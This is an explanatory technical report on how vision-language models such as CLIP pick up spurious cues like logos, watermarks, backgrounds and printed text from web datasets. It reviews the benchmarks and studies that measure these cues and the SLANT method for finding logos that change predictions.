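# Finding and removing spurious visual cues that vision-language models learn from web data

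## What a spurious visual cue is and how it changes a zero-shot prediction

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that relates images to text. Given a photograph and several candidate descriptions, it can pick the description that fits best, and some models can also answer questions about a picture in prose. Developers train them on images and captions from the web, far too many for anyone to look through. Besides their subjects, these images contain watermarks, shop signs, company logos and the usual scenery behind a given animal, and a model can learn to associate a label with one of these features. That feature is then a spurious cue, which is something visible in an image that pushes a model towards a label without being evidence for it.

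Pasting the Adidas logo onto a photo of a person can lead a model to classify the person as greedy, as Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues found in *SLANT* (2024), a toolkit that searches web images for misleading logos. Researchers try to find such cues, which is difficult in collections of billions of images, and to reduce their effect on existing models, if possible without retraining.

This report covers two kinds of vision-language model. A CLIP-type model has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which represents its input as a list of numbers called an embedding. The encoders are trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. It often receives the image through a CLIP-type encoder, so a fault in the encoder can reappear in the answers. The CLIP-type model is simpler, and a few lines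 of arithmetic can show how a cue changes its output.

### Training on captions, and the zero-shot rule

The type takes its name from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe how they trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image embedding v with every text embedding u:

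cos(v, u) = (v · u) / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

The value is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The batch has N² similarities, N for true pairs and N² − N for wrong ones. For each image, the training procedure turns its N similarities into probabilities and applies a penalty that grows as the probability of the image's own caption falls. It does the same for each caption over the N images, then adjusts both encoders slightly to reduce the penalty.

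This procedure doesn't specify which part of the image the model should use to match it to a caption. If a logo in the corner is enough to identify the right caption among the N candidates, the loss falls just as it would if the model had used the object itself.

Zero-shot classification, which means choosing among labels with no training on the task, reuses the same computation. The user writes each label into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and encodes the resulting sentences. The model compares the image with each of them, multiplies each similarity c by a scale s, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scaled values and divides each by their sum:

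p(label i) = exp(s · cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s · cⱼ)

The scale is a number that CLIP learns in training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100.

In an invented example with two labels, a photo of a parking meter has a similarity of 0.28 with "A photo of a parking meter." and 0.26 with "A photo of a traffic light." Multiplying by a scale of 100 gives 28 and 26, so the probability of "parking meter" is e²⁸ / (e²⁸ + e²⁶) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. Pasting a colourful logo into a corner of the photo leaves the meter in full view but moves the image embedding, and the similarities become 0.27 and 0.29. The probability of "parking meter" falls to about 12%, and the model predicts "traffic light" instead.

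The logo had to move the difference between the labels by only 0.04. Each hundredth of similarity multiplies the odds between two labels by e, or about 2.7, so small shifts in the embedding produce confident mistakes. The scale changes the confidence but not which label wins. Without it, the first result would have been 50.5% against 49.5% for the same label. A cue's effect also depends on the list of labels. If the choice had been between "parking meter" and "starfish", the same logo might have changed nothing.

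### The web collections

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that OpenAI collected image-text pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query, and that most replications now use open collections instead. Anyone tracing the origin of a cue in OpenAI's own model therefore has to search a substitute dataset.

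The smallest of the collections that matter here is Conceptual 12M, or CC12M. In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) gathered 12.4 million web images with their alt-text, the description that a web page supplies for readers who cannot see the picture. They used the recipe of an earlier and cleaner collection, CC3M, but relaxed its filters. Two annotators rated a sample of 100 captions and judged 76.6% of them a good fit or better, against 90.3% for CC3M. CC3M's captions have general terms in place of the names of people, organisations and places, but CC12M's captions have them only in place of people's names, so a company's name can appear in the caption of an image that shows its logo. The word "chevrolet" occurs once in CC3M and 12,181 times in CC12M.

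The nonprofit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) builds larger collections. For the first, *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) extracted images with alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept only the pairs that an existing CLIP model gave a similarity of at least 0.3. For *LAION-5B*, which has 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) set the threshold at 0.28 for English and 0.26 for everything else, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion images. A similarity of 0.28 is therefore already high, and the numbers in the parking-meter example are realistic. They also published a watermark-detector score for each image and advised against using the collection for deployed systems without carefully studying the biases of models trained on it.

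The filter keeps an image-text pair whenever CLIP's similarity score is high, regardless of the reason, so a pair stays in even if a watermark accounts for the match.

The original LAION-5B is no longer available. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took it offline. On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) announced a cleaned reissue, Re-LAION-5B, in "research" and "research-safe" versions. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, LAION removed 2,236 links, and the reissue has about 5.5 billion entries. Like the original, it lists web addresses rather than images, so a search can cover only the images that websites still serve.

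### Evidence for the label, and everything else

Qraitem and colleagues define their problem by dividing an image X, for a given label T, into the visual signal a model needs to predict T correctly and the spurious signal that comes from graphic symbols such as logos. Replacing "graphic symbols" with "anything else in the picture" extends the definition to backgrounds and watermarks.

An older definition, based on the training data, comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019). In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, they describe spurious correlations as misleading heuristics that hold for most training examples but not for all. This definition works well when the training set is available and someone can count the examples that fit the heuristic. When nobody outside the company has seen a model's training data, dividing the image is more practical, though a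 person must still decide what belongs on each side.

A third approach looks at the trained model. Captions usually name the main object and leave out its surroundings: the text is "a photo of a landbird", the picture shows a landbird in a wood. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, represent the missing words ("land background") by a text embedding uₛ and call a model biased when

p(v | u) ≈ p(v | u, uₛ) and p(u | v) ≈ p(u | v, uₛ)

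Adding the land background to the condition makes almost no difference, because the model behaves as if it were already there. As a result, the model matches a photo of a waterbird in a wood to "a photo of a landbird". The definition allows for the fault to be in either the text embedding or the image embedding. However, uₛ is hidden, and a researcher cannot determine from the conditions alone that land is spurious and feathers are not.

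That decision depends on the label, because a feature that is spurious for one task may be essential for another (Dai and Joshi, 2024, *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*). For example, a stretch of water is excellent evidence for the label "lake" but no evidence that the bird in front of it is a waterbird.

Even with the label fixed, some cases are easier than others. A drawing of a traffic light is evidence for "traffic light", and Qraitem and colleagues accordingly refuse to count a logo that contains one. A company logo that happens to be red, yellow and green is not evidence, since it represents no traffic light. (In the case they illustrate, the colours were red, green and blue, the logo belonged to a migrant education organisation, and the object in the photo was a parking meter.)

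The Apple logo is harder to classify. Their search returned it repeatedly for the label "iPod", and they treat it as spurious while conceding some connection in meaning. Because Apple makes the iPod, a logo on the casing is a good reason to answer "iPod" when a photo shows a small music player and the only question is which company made it. The same logo in the corner of a starfish photo is irrelevant to what the photo shows. The logo is probably best treated as weak evidence that a model can weigh far too heavily, and whether to call it spurious depends on where it appears and what the other labels are. No automatic procedure settles this, so any count of "spurious logos" includes some judgements of this sort.

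### Two ways to test for a cue

One way to test a suspected cue is to insert it into an image and compare the model's output before and after. Everything else stays the same, so the edit must have caused any change. But the comparison doesn't show which property of the edit was responsible. A pasted patch also covers part of the picture, and perhaps any patch would have had the same effect. Qraitem and colleagues therefore pasted randomly chosen logos as a control and found no significant change in performance overall, which suggests that the effect depends on the particular logos.

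Removing a suspected cue can show how it affects a prediction. When Dai and Joshi erased the backgrounds from pictures of birds, CLIP became better at recognising landbirds that had stood against water and waterbirds that had stood against land. It became worse, with all three image encoders they tried, at recognising waterbirds that had stood against water, while its recognition of landbirds on land changed comparatively little. The decline for waterbirds on water shows that the background had helped when it matched the bird.

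An insertion test shows that a cue can change a prediction in an edited image, but not that it does so in ordinary photographs, where a logo may be small, creased on a shirt or half out of frame. The test also doesn't measure how often this happens.

Dai and Joshi also compared natural images with and without the cue. They collected between 800 and 1,000 images for each of several categories, all without the object named in the prompt, and measured how similar the images were to the prompt. Desert photos without a camel were markedly closer to "a photo of a camel" than the comparison scenes were, and pastures without cows were close to "a photo of a cow". For "a photo of a dog", they found no such difference between forests and deserts.

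The comparison is useful because these are unedited pictures like those a deployed model would receive, but deserts differ from pastures in many ways, and the result cannot identify which difference matters. Dai and Joshi conclude that the text embeddings carry the unwanted context, but the result doesn't establish this. The similarity score depends on both the text and image embeddings, so an image encoder whose embeddings of deserts partly resembled those of camels would produce the same numbers.

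A test can also fall between the two. *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) cut the target (the bird, or in portraits the hair) out of 1,500 images and measured which of two labels the model favoured for what remained. This tended to be the label it favoured for the whole image. The result suggests that the model relies on what surrounds the target, but it is only a correlation. If most birds in the sample appear against the background typical of their label, even a model that judged whole images by the bird alone would show it.

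### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

Two datasets are the standard benchmarks, and they correspond roughly to the two tests. Waterbirds is a large-scale insertion test. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection, which included an outline of each bird, and placed them on new backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird is divided equally between the two backgrounds.

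CelebA contains more than 200,000 real portraits, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the suspected cue is the person's gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. Researchers did not create the correlation between hair color and gender and cannot undo it, so a difference in a model's predictions for blond women and blond men may have causes other than gender, such as lighting or hair length.

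In both datasets, combining two labels with two values of the cue gives four groups. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over all images. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group comes out lowest. An invented result for a dataset built like Waterbirds shows the difference:

| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 400 | 380 | 95% | 76% |
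| Landbird on water | 400 | 300 | 75% | 4% |
| Waterbird on land | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1% |
| Waterbird on water | 100 | 90 | 90% | 19% |

The model classifies 810 of 1,000 images correctly, an average accuracy of 81%. Its worst-group accuracy is 40%. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set because the test set is artificially balanced. With their weights, the same predictions give an average of 0.76 × 95 + 0.04 × 75 + 0.01 × 40 + 0.19 × 90 = 92.7%, while worst-group accuracy stays at 40%.

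Differences this large also occur in real models. When Sagawa and colleagues trained an image classifier on Waterbirds with standard methods, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA, it was 94.8% and 41.1%. Those classifiers learned the correlation from the dataset's own training images. A CLIP-type model in zero-shot use has never trained on those images, so any preference it has for matching backgrounds must come from web data. Yet when Ye and colleagues tested a large version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, on Waterbirds, its accuracy was 88.6% on average and 27.6% in the worst group, where random guessing between the two labels would get about 50%.

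Low worst-group accuracy can have causes other than the background. The model might rarely answer "waterbird" on any background because the word is unusual. Comparing groups with the same label controls for this. In the table, the model recognises 90% of waterbirds on water but only 40% on land, and only the background differs between the two groups. Faulty labels can also lower the accuracy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes a known error in Waterbirds, where three species labelled as waterbirds should be landbirds, so a model's correct answer can be marked wrong.

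Published figures also disagree. For zero-shot ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, Wu and Cai report 84.4% average accuracy and 45.3% in the worst group, almost 18 points above the worst-group figure of Ye and colleagues. On CelebA, the two papers differ by about 7 points on the average (87.6% and 80.5%) but only about 1 point on the worst group (72.8% and 74.0%). Weighting the groups differently could explain a gap between averages but not one between worst groups, so something else must differ on Waterbirds, perhaps the wording of the prompts. A worst-group accuracy of 50% on Waterbirds could be an improvement of about 22 points or about 5, depending on which paper's baseline is used.

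## How associations in web data pass into the model

The simplest explanation for why a CLIP-type model prefers matching backgrounds is that the word and the background often occurred together in the web data, and the model associates them roughly in proportion to how often they did. Testing this requires counting what the images themselves show, because captions leave out most of it.

### Counting people in LAION-400M

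Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) produced such counts for people in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They wanted to know how often a word such as "sailor" accompanies a picture of a man or of a woman, and whether models trained on the data show the same imbalance. A person's gender is a different kind of cue from a logo or a forest, but like them it is visible in the image and is not evidence for the word.

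They worked from a copy of LAION-400M downloaded in September 2022, with 375.7 million image-text pairs. The object detector YOLOv11 drew boxes around people, and they kept the 276.8 million boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25, a low threshold meant to miss few people. One person checked 200 images and found 82.5% correct, while 10% had a box around something that was not human and 7.5% lacked a box for at least one person. They then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

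To label perceived gender, Girrbach and colleagues had three multimodal language models classify a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. They selected 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed (two out of three sufficed for some of the rare "mixed" cases) and used most of them to fine-tune SigLIP, a CLIP-type model, which then labelled the whole collection. The fine-tuned model matched 97.2% of the labels held back for testing, but this overstates its accuracy because those labels came from the same three models, mostly from cases on which they agreed. Its accuracy was 95% on Phase and 90% on FACET, two existing datasets of people.

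Two people also labelled 648 images, and the classifier never confused male with female. It disagreed with them mainly where they had chosen "unclear" or "mixed", and in some of these cases it had inferred a gender from clothing although the person was mostly hidden. This is a small concern, because a labelling model that guesses gender from context can add to the correlations it is used to measure.

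The seven-category labels for perceived race or ethnicity came from a similar procedure and are less certain. Agreement between the classifier and humans, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.638. Agreement between the two humans was only slightly higher, at 0.654.

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. Among images whose captions contain one of 63 crime-related words, the share of men was 57% above its usual level, the share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% above, and the share of people perceived as Black was 51% above. The shares of White and East Asian people were each 22% below. A crime word in a caption may refer to a film or a victim, so these figures measure only how often the words and groups appear together in the data.

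### Predicting a model's bias from the counts

For each word c, such as an occupation, Girrbach and colleagues took the images whose captions contain it and which show only women or only men. The dataset bias is the share showing women. They measured the bias of a CLIP-type model on a separate set of pictures, F of women and M of men:

d(c) = [mean of cos(x, c) over x in F − mean of cos(y, c) over y in M] / standard deviation of cos(w, c) over all w in F and M

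In an invented example, 850 of 1,000 "nurse" images show women, so the dataset bias is 0.85. If the text embedding of "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.24 with pictures of women and 0.22 with pictures of men, and the standard deviation is 0.02, then d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, is 1. Each word is a point with two values, its dataset bias and its d, and the regression fits the best straight line through the points.

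The study used two lists of words, keeping only words that occurred at least 100 times in the captions. For the larger list, with 2,261 words, and a CLIP-type model trained on LAION-400M, the linear fit explained 71% of the variance in model bias when the test pictures also came from LAION-400M. With two other sets of pictures, it explained 57% and 64%. The pattern held across 12 CLIP-type models. The fit was weaker for the smaller list, which has more general words, many of them adjectives that often describe things other than people.

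They also tested Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. For each word, they generated pictures until 100 showed exactly one person of clear gender or they had made 500, and used the share of women as the measure of the model's bias. The line explained 64% of the variance for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, so the counts came from a similar collection rather than from the models' own training data.

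Girrbach and colleagues report that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of gender bias. This is the share of the variation in bias between words that the fit explains, not the share of the bias towards women for a word such as "nurse" that comes from the data. A line that explains 65% of the variance still has a typical error of √0.35, or 59%, of the original standard deviation, so its prediction for an individual word can be far off. The percentage also doesn't measure amplification. If a model doubled every bias in its data, the line would be steeper but fit just as well.

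Several things could explain the remaining 30–40%. A word may acquire a bias indirectly, from another word that often appears beside it. The relation may be curved, though more flexible functions explained only one to three percentage points more than a straight line. Labelling errors add noise, and the training procedure may strengthen some associations and weaken others.

The fit also does not establish that the co-occurrences caused the bias, because nobody changed the pictures and retrained a model. Captions about nurses may also contain "she" more often, and a model could learn the association partly from such words. If so, balancing male and female nurses in the images might leave some of the bias. The counts also depend on an earlier model, because LAION kept only image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as similar. If CLIP scored "nurse" higher when the picture showed a woman,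 the filter would have made women more common among the nurses in the collection than they were on the web. For race and ethnicity, the regression was inconclusive because too few words occurred often enough with people who were not White.

### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

Training models on deliberately chosen data comes closer to a causal experiment. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) did this for printed text, a very common cue, in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*. They first ran a text-recognition model over almost 2 billion images from LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. The model found text in 54.6% of them, and in 33% at least one recognised word also appeared in the caption, which they call a parrot caption. About 15% of all caption words exactly matched recognised words, or about 30% when allowing for small recognition errors.

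Words printed in an image are especially useful for picking out its caption in a training batch. Several captions may describe a dog, but probably only one contains the slogan on a particular poster.

To measure how much CLIP uses the text in images, Lin and colleagues painted over it, filling the area from the surrounding pixels. This lowered the average similarity between the images and their captions from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas shaped like the text in other images lowered it only to 0.326, so damage to the picture explains little of the fall. CLIP multiplies similarities by 100 before comparing captions, so adding the 0.029 difference between these two results to one caption's similarity would multiply its odds against another caption by about 17.

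LAION's CLIP-based filter then passes this preference for matching text on to the next model, since text that matches the caption helps a pair over the similarity threshold. In CC12M, whose collectors did not filter with CLIP, 37% of images contain text and only 6% of caption words match it exactly. We would expect this contrast with LAION if the filter favours parrot captions, although the two collections also differ in other ways. OpenCLIP, an open replication trained on LAION-2B, also responds more strongly to text than OpenAI's CLIP, which did the filtering. For single words printed on a blank background, the average similarity between picture and word was 0.368 for OpenCLIP and 0.317 for OpenAI's model.

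In their training experiment, Lin and colleagues found that text in images did little harm unless the captions repeated it. They trained the same kind of model on different subsets of 3 million pairs from LAION-2B and tested each model on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Zero-shot accuracy was 20.4% after training on a random subset, 22.8% when no image contained text, and 7.1% when every image did. When every image contained text but no caption repeated it, accuracy was 19.3%. When every image contained all the words of its caption, accuracy was 1.2%.

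This is much better evidence than a correlation, but Lin and colleagues selected existing pairs instead of editing them, so the subsets also differ in subject. Images that contain their whole caption are often posters or book covers, and their captions are shorter. A model trained on them would probably be poor at recognising animals for that reason as well.

Removing all text also makes a model worse at reading text in pictures, which is often useful. A brand name on a bottle, for example, is good evidence of what is in it, but a model has to recognise the letters to use that evidence. BLIP, another vision-language model, scored 15.4% on questions about text in pictures after training on a random subset, 19.1% when every training image contained text and 13.7% when none did. On questions that required no text recognition, training on images with text lowered its score from 71.1% to 68.9%.

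### The carton watermark

A model can also respond to printed marks without needing to understand them. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle of many ImageNet training photographs of the class "carton". The watermark names a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, has the watermark. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, recognised only 48% of these carton photographs, compared with 76% of validation images overall.

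Li and colleagues then placed a transparent watermark on every validation image, with the characters 捷径 ("shortcut") repeated three times. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% over all classes but rose by 40 percentage points on cartons. The wording differed from that in the training images, so the presence of such a watermark mattered more than its wording.

The watermark raised the accuracy of zero-shot CLIP-type models on cartons by 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues also found watermarked carton photographs in LAION, so the association plausibly came from web data. This evidence is limited, because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, and 12 points are six photographs. The watermark also lowered these models' overall accuracy by 4 to 5 points, but it raised the average probability of "carton" by no more than 0.03 points, against 7.56 for ResNet-50. Most of the lost accuracy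 must therefore have another cause, such as the characters covering part of the object. The watermark helped CLIP recognise cartons but seldom made it mistake other objects for them. Bykov et al. (2023), in *Mark My Words*, dispute the common belief that the Chinese watermarks in ImageNet affect only the carton class.

### When reducing one cue strengthens another

Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study how reducing a model's reliance on one spurious cue can increase its reliance on another. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background with another object beside it, and the task is to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training images, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the car type 95% of the time, and so does the object (such as a stop sign or a cow).

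With standard training, accuracy fell by about 15 points when only the background was misleading, by 11 when only the object was, and by 69 when both were. Li and colleagues then tried group distributionally robust optimisation, a training method that concentrates on the groups with the highest loss. When they gave it labels for the background alone, the drop from misleading backgrounds shrank to 4 points, but the drop from misleading objects grew to 27. With labels for the object alone, the drop from misleading objects almost disappeared, but the drop from misleading backgrounds grew to 31. With labels for both, the drop shrank to 11 points for backgrounds and 4 for objects.

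In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) offers an explanation based on a simple linear model. The object and each cue contribute weights to a sum, and each weight is positive if it favors the correct label and negative if it favors the wrong one. The prediction is correct if the sum is positive, and removing a cue removes its weight from the sum.

In an invented example, the car has a weight of 2, the background 3 and the second object 1.5. If only the background is misleading, the sum is 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5 and the model is right. Removing the second object as a cue leaves 2 − 3 = −1 and makes the model wrong, because that object happened to offset part of the background's effect. In the worst group, where both cues mislead, the sum rises from −2.5 to −1. Removing a cue in this additive model can harm some groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy.

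Alavi tested the prediction on images composed like those in Waterbirds, with an added watermark as a second cue. When training removed the watermark's influence, accuracy on images in which only the background was misleading fell from 91.9% to 86.2%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 85.8%. Removing the background's influence as well raised it to 98.2%. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who discloses that AI tools helped to develop the theory, draft the proofs and design the experiments. The numerical checks agree with the theory, but real networks may not simply add their cues together.

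These findings all concern models trained for the task. Li and colleagues also tested large zero-shot CLIP models, which did not rely on any of the three cues examined (watermark, texture and background) more than a standard ImageNet classifier of similar size did. Inference-time mitigation could have the same side effect, since a CLIP-type model uses many cues at once, but these results do not demonstrate it. They are still a reason to report accuracy for every group, because worst-group accuracy can improve while another group's accuracy falls.

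### Animals in unusual places

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, CounterAnimal, to test models on ordinary photographs rather than images edited to include cars or watermarks. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people post pictures of wildlife. They removed poor or ambiguous photographs by hand and labelled the background of the rest as snow, grass, water, sky and so on.

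A CLIP-type model, ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, then classified the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. An animal stayed in the dataset if the model's accuracy for it differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. Photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy became the "easy" group, and those with the background that gave the lowest became the "hard" group. The final dataset has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but only 70.91% on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.76% against the sky and 41.84% in trees.

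Wang and colleagues tested many other CLIP-type models on the same photographs. In the model names below, B, L and bigG are increasing sizes, and the number is the width in pixels of the square patches the encoder cuts the image into. DataComp-1B is a web dataset with stricter quality filtering. The last column is the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones, calculated from their figures.

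| Image encoder | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11 | 52.17 | 20.94 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18 | 53.18 | 20.00 | 1.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.08 | 56.56 | 16.52 | 1.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.36 | 64.24 | 16.12 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.90 | 63.31 | 17.59 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23 | 66.27 | 15.96 | 1.9 |
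| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.10 | 2.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57 | 76.96 | 10.61 | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models depend less on the background, and that better data helps but more data of the same kind helps little. The drops fit these conclusions. For example, going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which has about five times as much data, reduces the drop by only one or two points.

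But the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs, measured in percentage points, tends to shrink as a model approaches 100% on both, whatever the reason for its improvement. The ratio of errors between the two groups has not shrunk in the same way. The best models make far fewer mistakes than the weakest, yet they still make almost twice as many on hard photographs as on easy ones. Larger models and better data improve recognition in general, but it is less clear that they reduce dependence on background.

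### Does the gap come from the background?

CounterAnimal used one model's failures to determine its groups, which guaranteed a gap for that model. Picking the best and worst of several backgrounds exaggerates the gap, because some backgrounds will look good or bad by chance. That model's drop over the whole dataset was 30.18 points, the largest of any model tested. The other models were not used in the selection, so their drops of 9 to 24 points are evidence that the hard photographs are harder for CLIP-type models generally. Wang and colleagues also left out ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M when they compared model sizes and datasets.

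The way they chose these photographs does undermine another of their findings, that classifiers trained on ImageNet lose less accuracy on them than CLIP-type models do. They chose photographs on which a CLIP-type model did poorly. If they had chosen ones on which an ImageNet classifier did poorly, the result might well have been reversed.

Testing more models does not show that the background is responsible, because pose, distance and background change together. A flamingo photographed against the sky is usually flying, whereas one in water is standing, and a vulture in a tree may be half hidden by branches.

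Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to separate them by finding the part of the image on which a prediction depends. Their method, which they call cluster-based concept importance, works on a trained CLIP-type model:

1. The encoder produces an embedding for every patch of the image, and a clustering algorithm groups similar patches, so that water might form one cluster and a bird's body another.
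2. For each cluster k, the method blocks the encoder's attention to those patches in every layer and computes the image embedding again.
3. The importance of the cluster is the resulting fall in similarity with the label, Δsₖ = s − sₖ. Dividing each fall by the sum of all of them gives the weights for a heat map.

To check the heat maps, they gradually replaced the most important pixels with noise, and accuracy fell faster than with any competing method they tested. They then outlined the animal with a segmentation tool and counted a wrong answer as background-driven if its heat map overlapped mainly with the background.

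On CounterAnimal, a ViT-B/16 model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, a gap of 14.5 percentage points. The background caused only 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard ones. These background errors affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, so they would explain less than 1.5 points of the gap. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as when it classified a jaguar as a cheetah while the heat map highlighted the animal.

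These figures probably understate the role of the background. The heat map shows what supports the winning label, but a prediction depends on the difference between two labels' similarity to the image. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the animal contributes 0.20 to the similarity with both "jaguar" and "cheetah", while dry grass contributes 0.01 to "jaguar" and 0.03 to "cheetah". The heat map for "cheetah" will lie almost entirely on the animal, so the method will count the error as a confusion between similar species, even though only the grass favoured "cheetah". Agarwal and colleagues are right that a fall in accuracy does not prove reliance on the background, but their own measure does not rule it out.

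Their new dataset, COVAR, is a more direct test because each subject appears in every setting and CLIP's mistakes no longer define the groups. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, which include animals and objects such as airships, and used an image-editing model to place each subject in 20 different settings, producing 33,000 images. They then altered each image in 11 ways, by resizing the subject, changing the viewpoint, or flipping, shifting, cropping or rotating the picture, which brought the total to 396,000.

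ViT-B/16's accuracy was on average 23.78 points lower on the photographs with changed backgrounds than on the originals. It barely fell for three classes but fell by more than 50 points for three others. The share of background-driven errors was 15.6%, more than twice that on CounterAnimal. The drop in accuracy probably overstates the effect in ordinary photographs, because the editing model may have damaged some subjects and some pairings of subject and background are odder than anything on iNaturalist.

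Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP-type models on the full dataset. Average accuracy ranged from 36.4% to 56.8%. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy the most in 12 models, and shrinking the subject lowered it the most in the other six. Shrinking also raised the share of background-driven errors to between 28% and 51%, whereas changing the viewpoint affected it much less. A smaller subject gives the encoder less information about the subject and more about the background. Part of the rise may also come from the method, since a tiny animal covers few patches and can be grouped in the same cluster as its surroundings.

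When only the background was changed, larger models did not have a smaller share of background-driven errors. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the share was 16.9% for ViT-L, 16.4% for ViT-H and 17.8% for the much larger ViT-bigG. Agarwal and colleagues argue that carefully selected training data reduces dependence on backgrounds, but their figures support this only weakly. For ViT-L/14, the share was 15.7% with DataComp-1B, 16.9% with LAION-2B and 17.1% with OpenAI's data. For ViT-B/32, the DataComp model did worse than OpenAI's, at 23.6% against 14.0%.

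## Searching a bank of web logos for those that change predictions

Researchers found the carton watermark by looking through photographs, and the tests of backgrounds began with a cue that somebody already suspected. It is harder to guess which logos change predictions, because web collections contain tens of thousands of them and nobody would think to paste a migrant education organisation's emblem onto a photo of a parking meter. With SLANT, Qraitem and colleagues collected logos into a bank, pasted each one onto images from a task, and ranked the logos by how often the model then gave a chosen label.

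### Building the bank

Carefully selected test collections such as ImageNet contain few logos and don't label the ones they have. Web collections contain many, often as images that show nothing else. To extract these from CC12M, Qraitem and colleagues used a CLIP model trained on LAION data and a set P of prompts describing logos. Every image x received the score

score(x) = Σₚ CLIPScore(x, p), summed over the prompts p in P

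CLIPScore is the cosine similarity of image and prompt, multiplied by a constant and with negative values set to zero. Summing over several prompts makes the ranking less dependent on the wording of any one of them. The top 1% of images, about 87,000, became CC12M-LogoBank. (One percent of the original 12.4 million would be 124,000. CC12M supplies web addresses rather than images, and many of the addresses have probably stopped working.)

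In a manual check of 200 images from the bank, four (2%) were not logos. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. Such errors matter little, because a stray photograph is just one more candidate, and a person will see it if it scores highly.

The search covers only the logos in the bank. A CLIP model selected them, so the bank leaves out any symbol that CLIP does not recognise as a logo, even if that symbol could change a prediction. Finding no harmful logo for a label would therefore not prove that none exists.

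### Scoring each logo

The search needs a target label T, such as "traffic light", a set D of task images and a model M. It has five steps:

1. Paste logo a into the same corner of every image x in D, which gives an edited image f(x, a).
2. Have the model classify every edited image.
3. Compute the share of edited images that receive the target label: Spurious(a) = (number of images x in D for which M(f(x, a)) = T) / (number of images in D).
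4. Repeat this for every logo in the bank, sort the logos by score and keep the top 50.
5. Have a person remove any of the 50 that really depict the target, such as a drawing of a traffic light.

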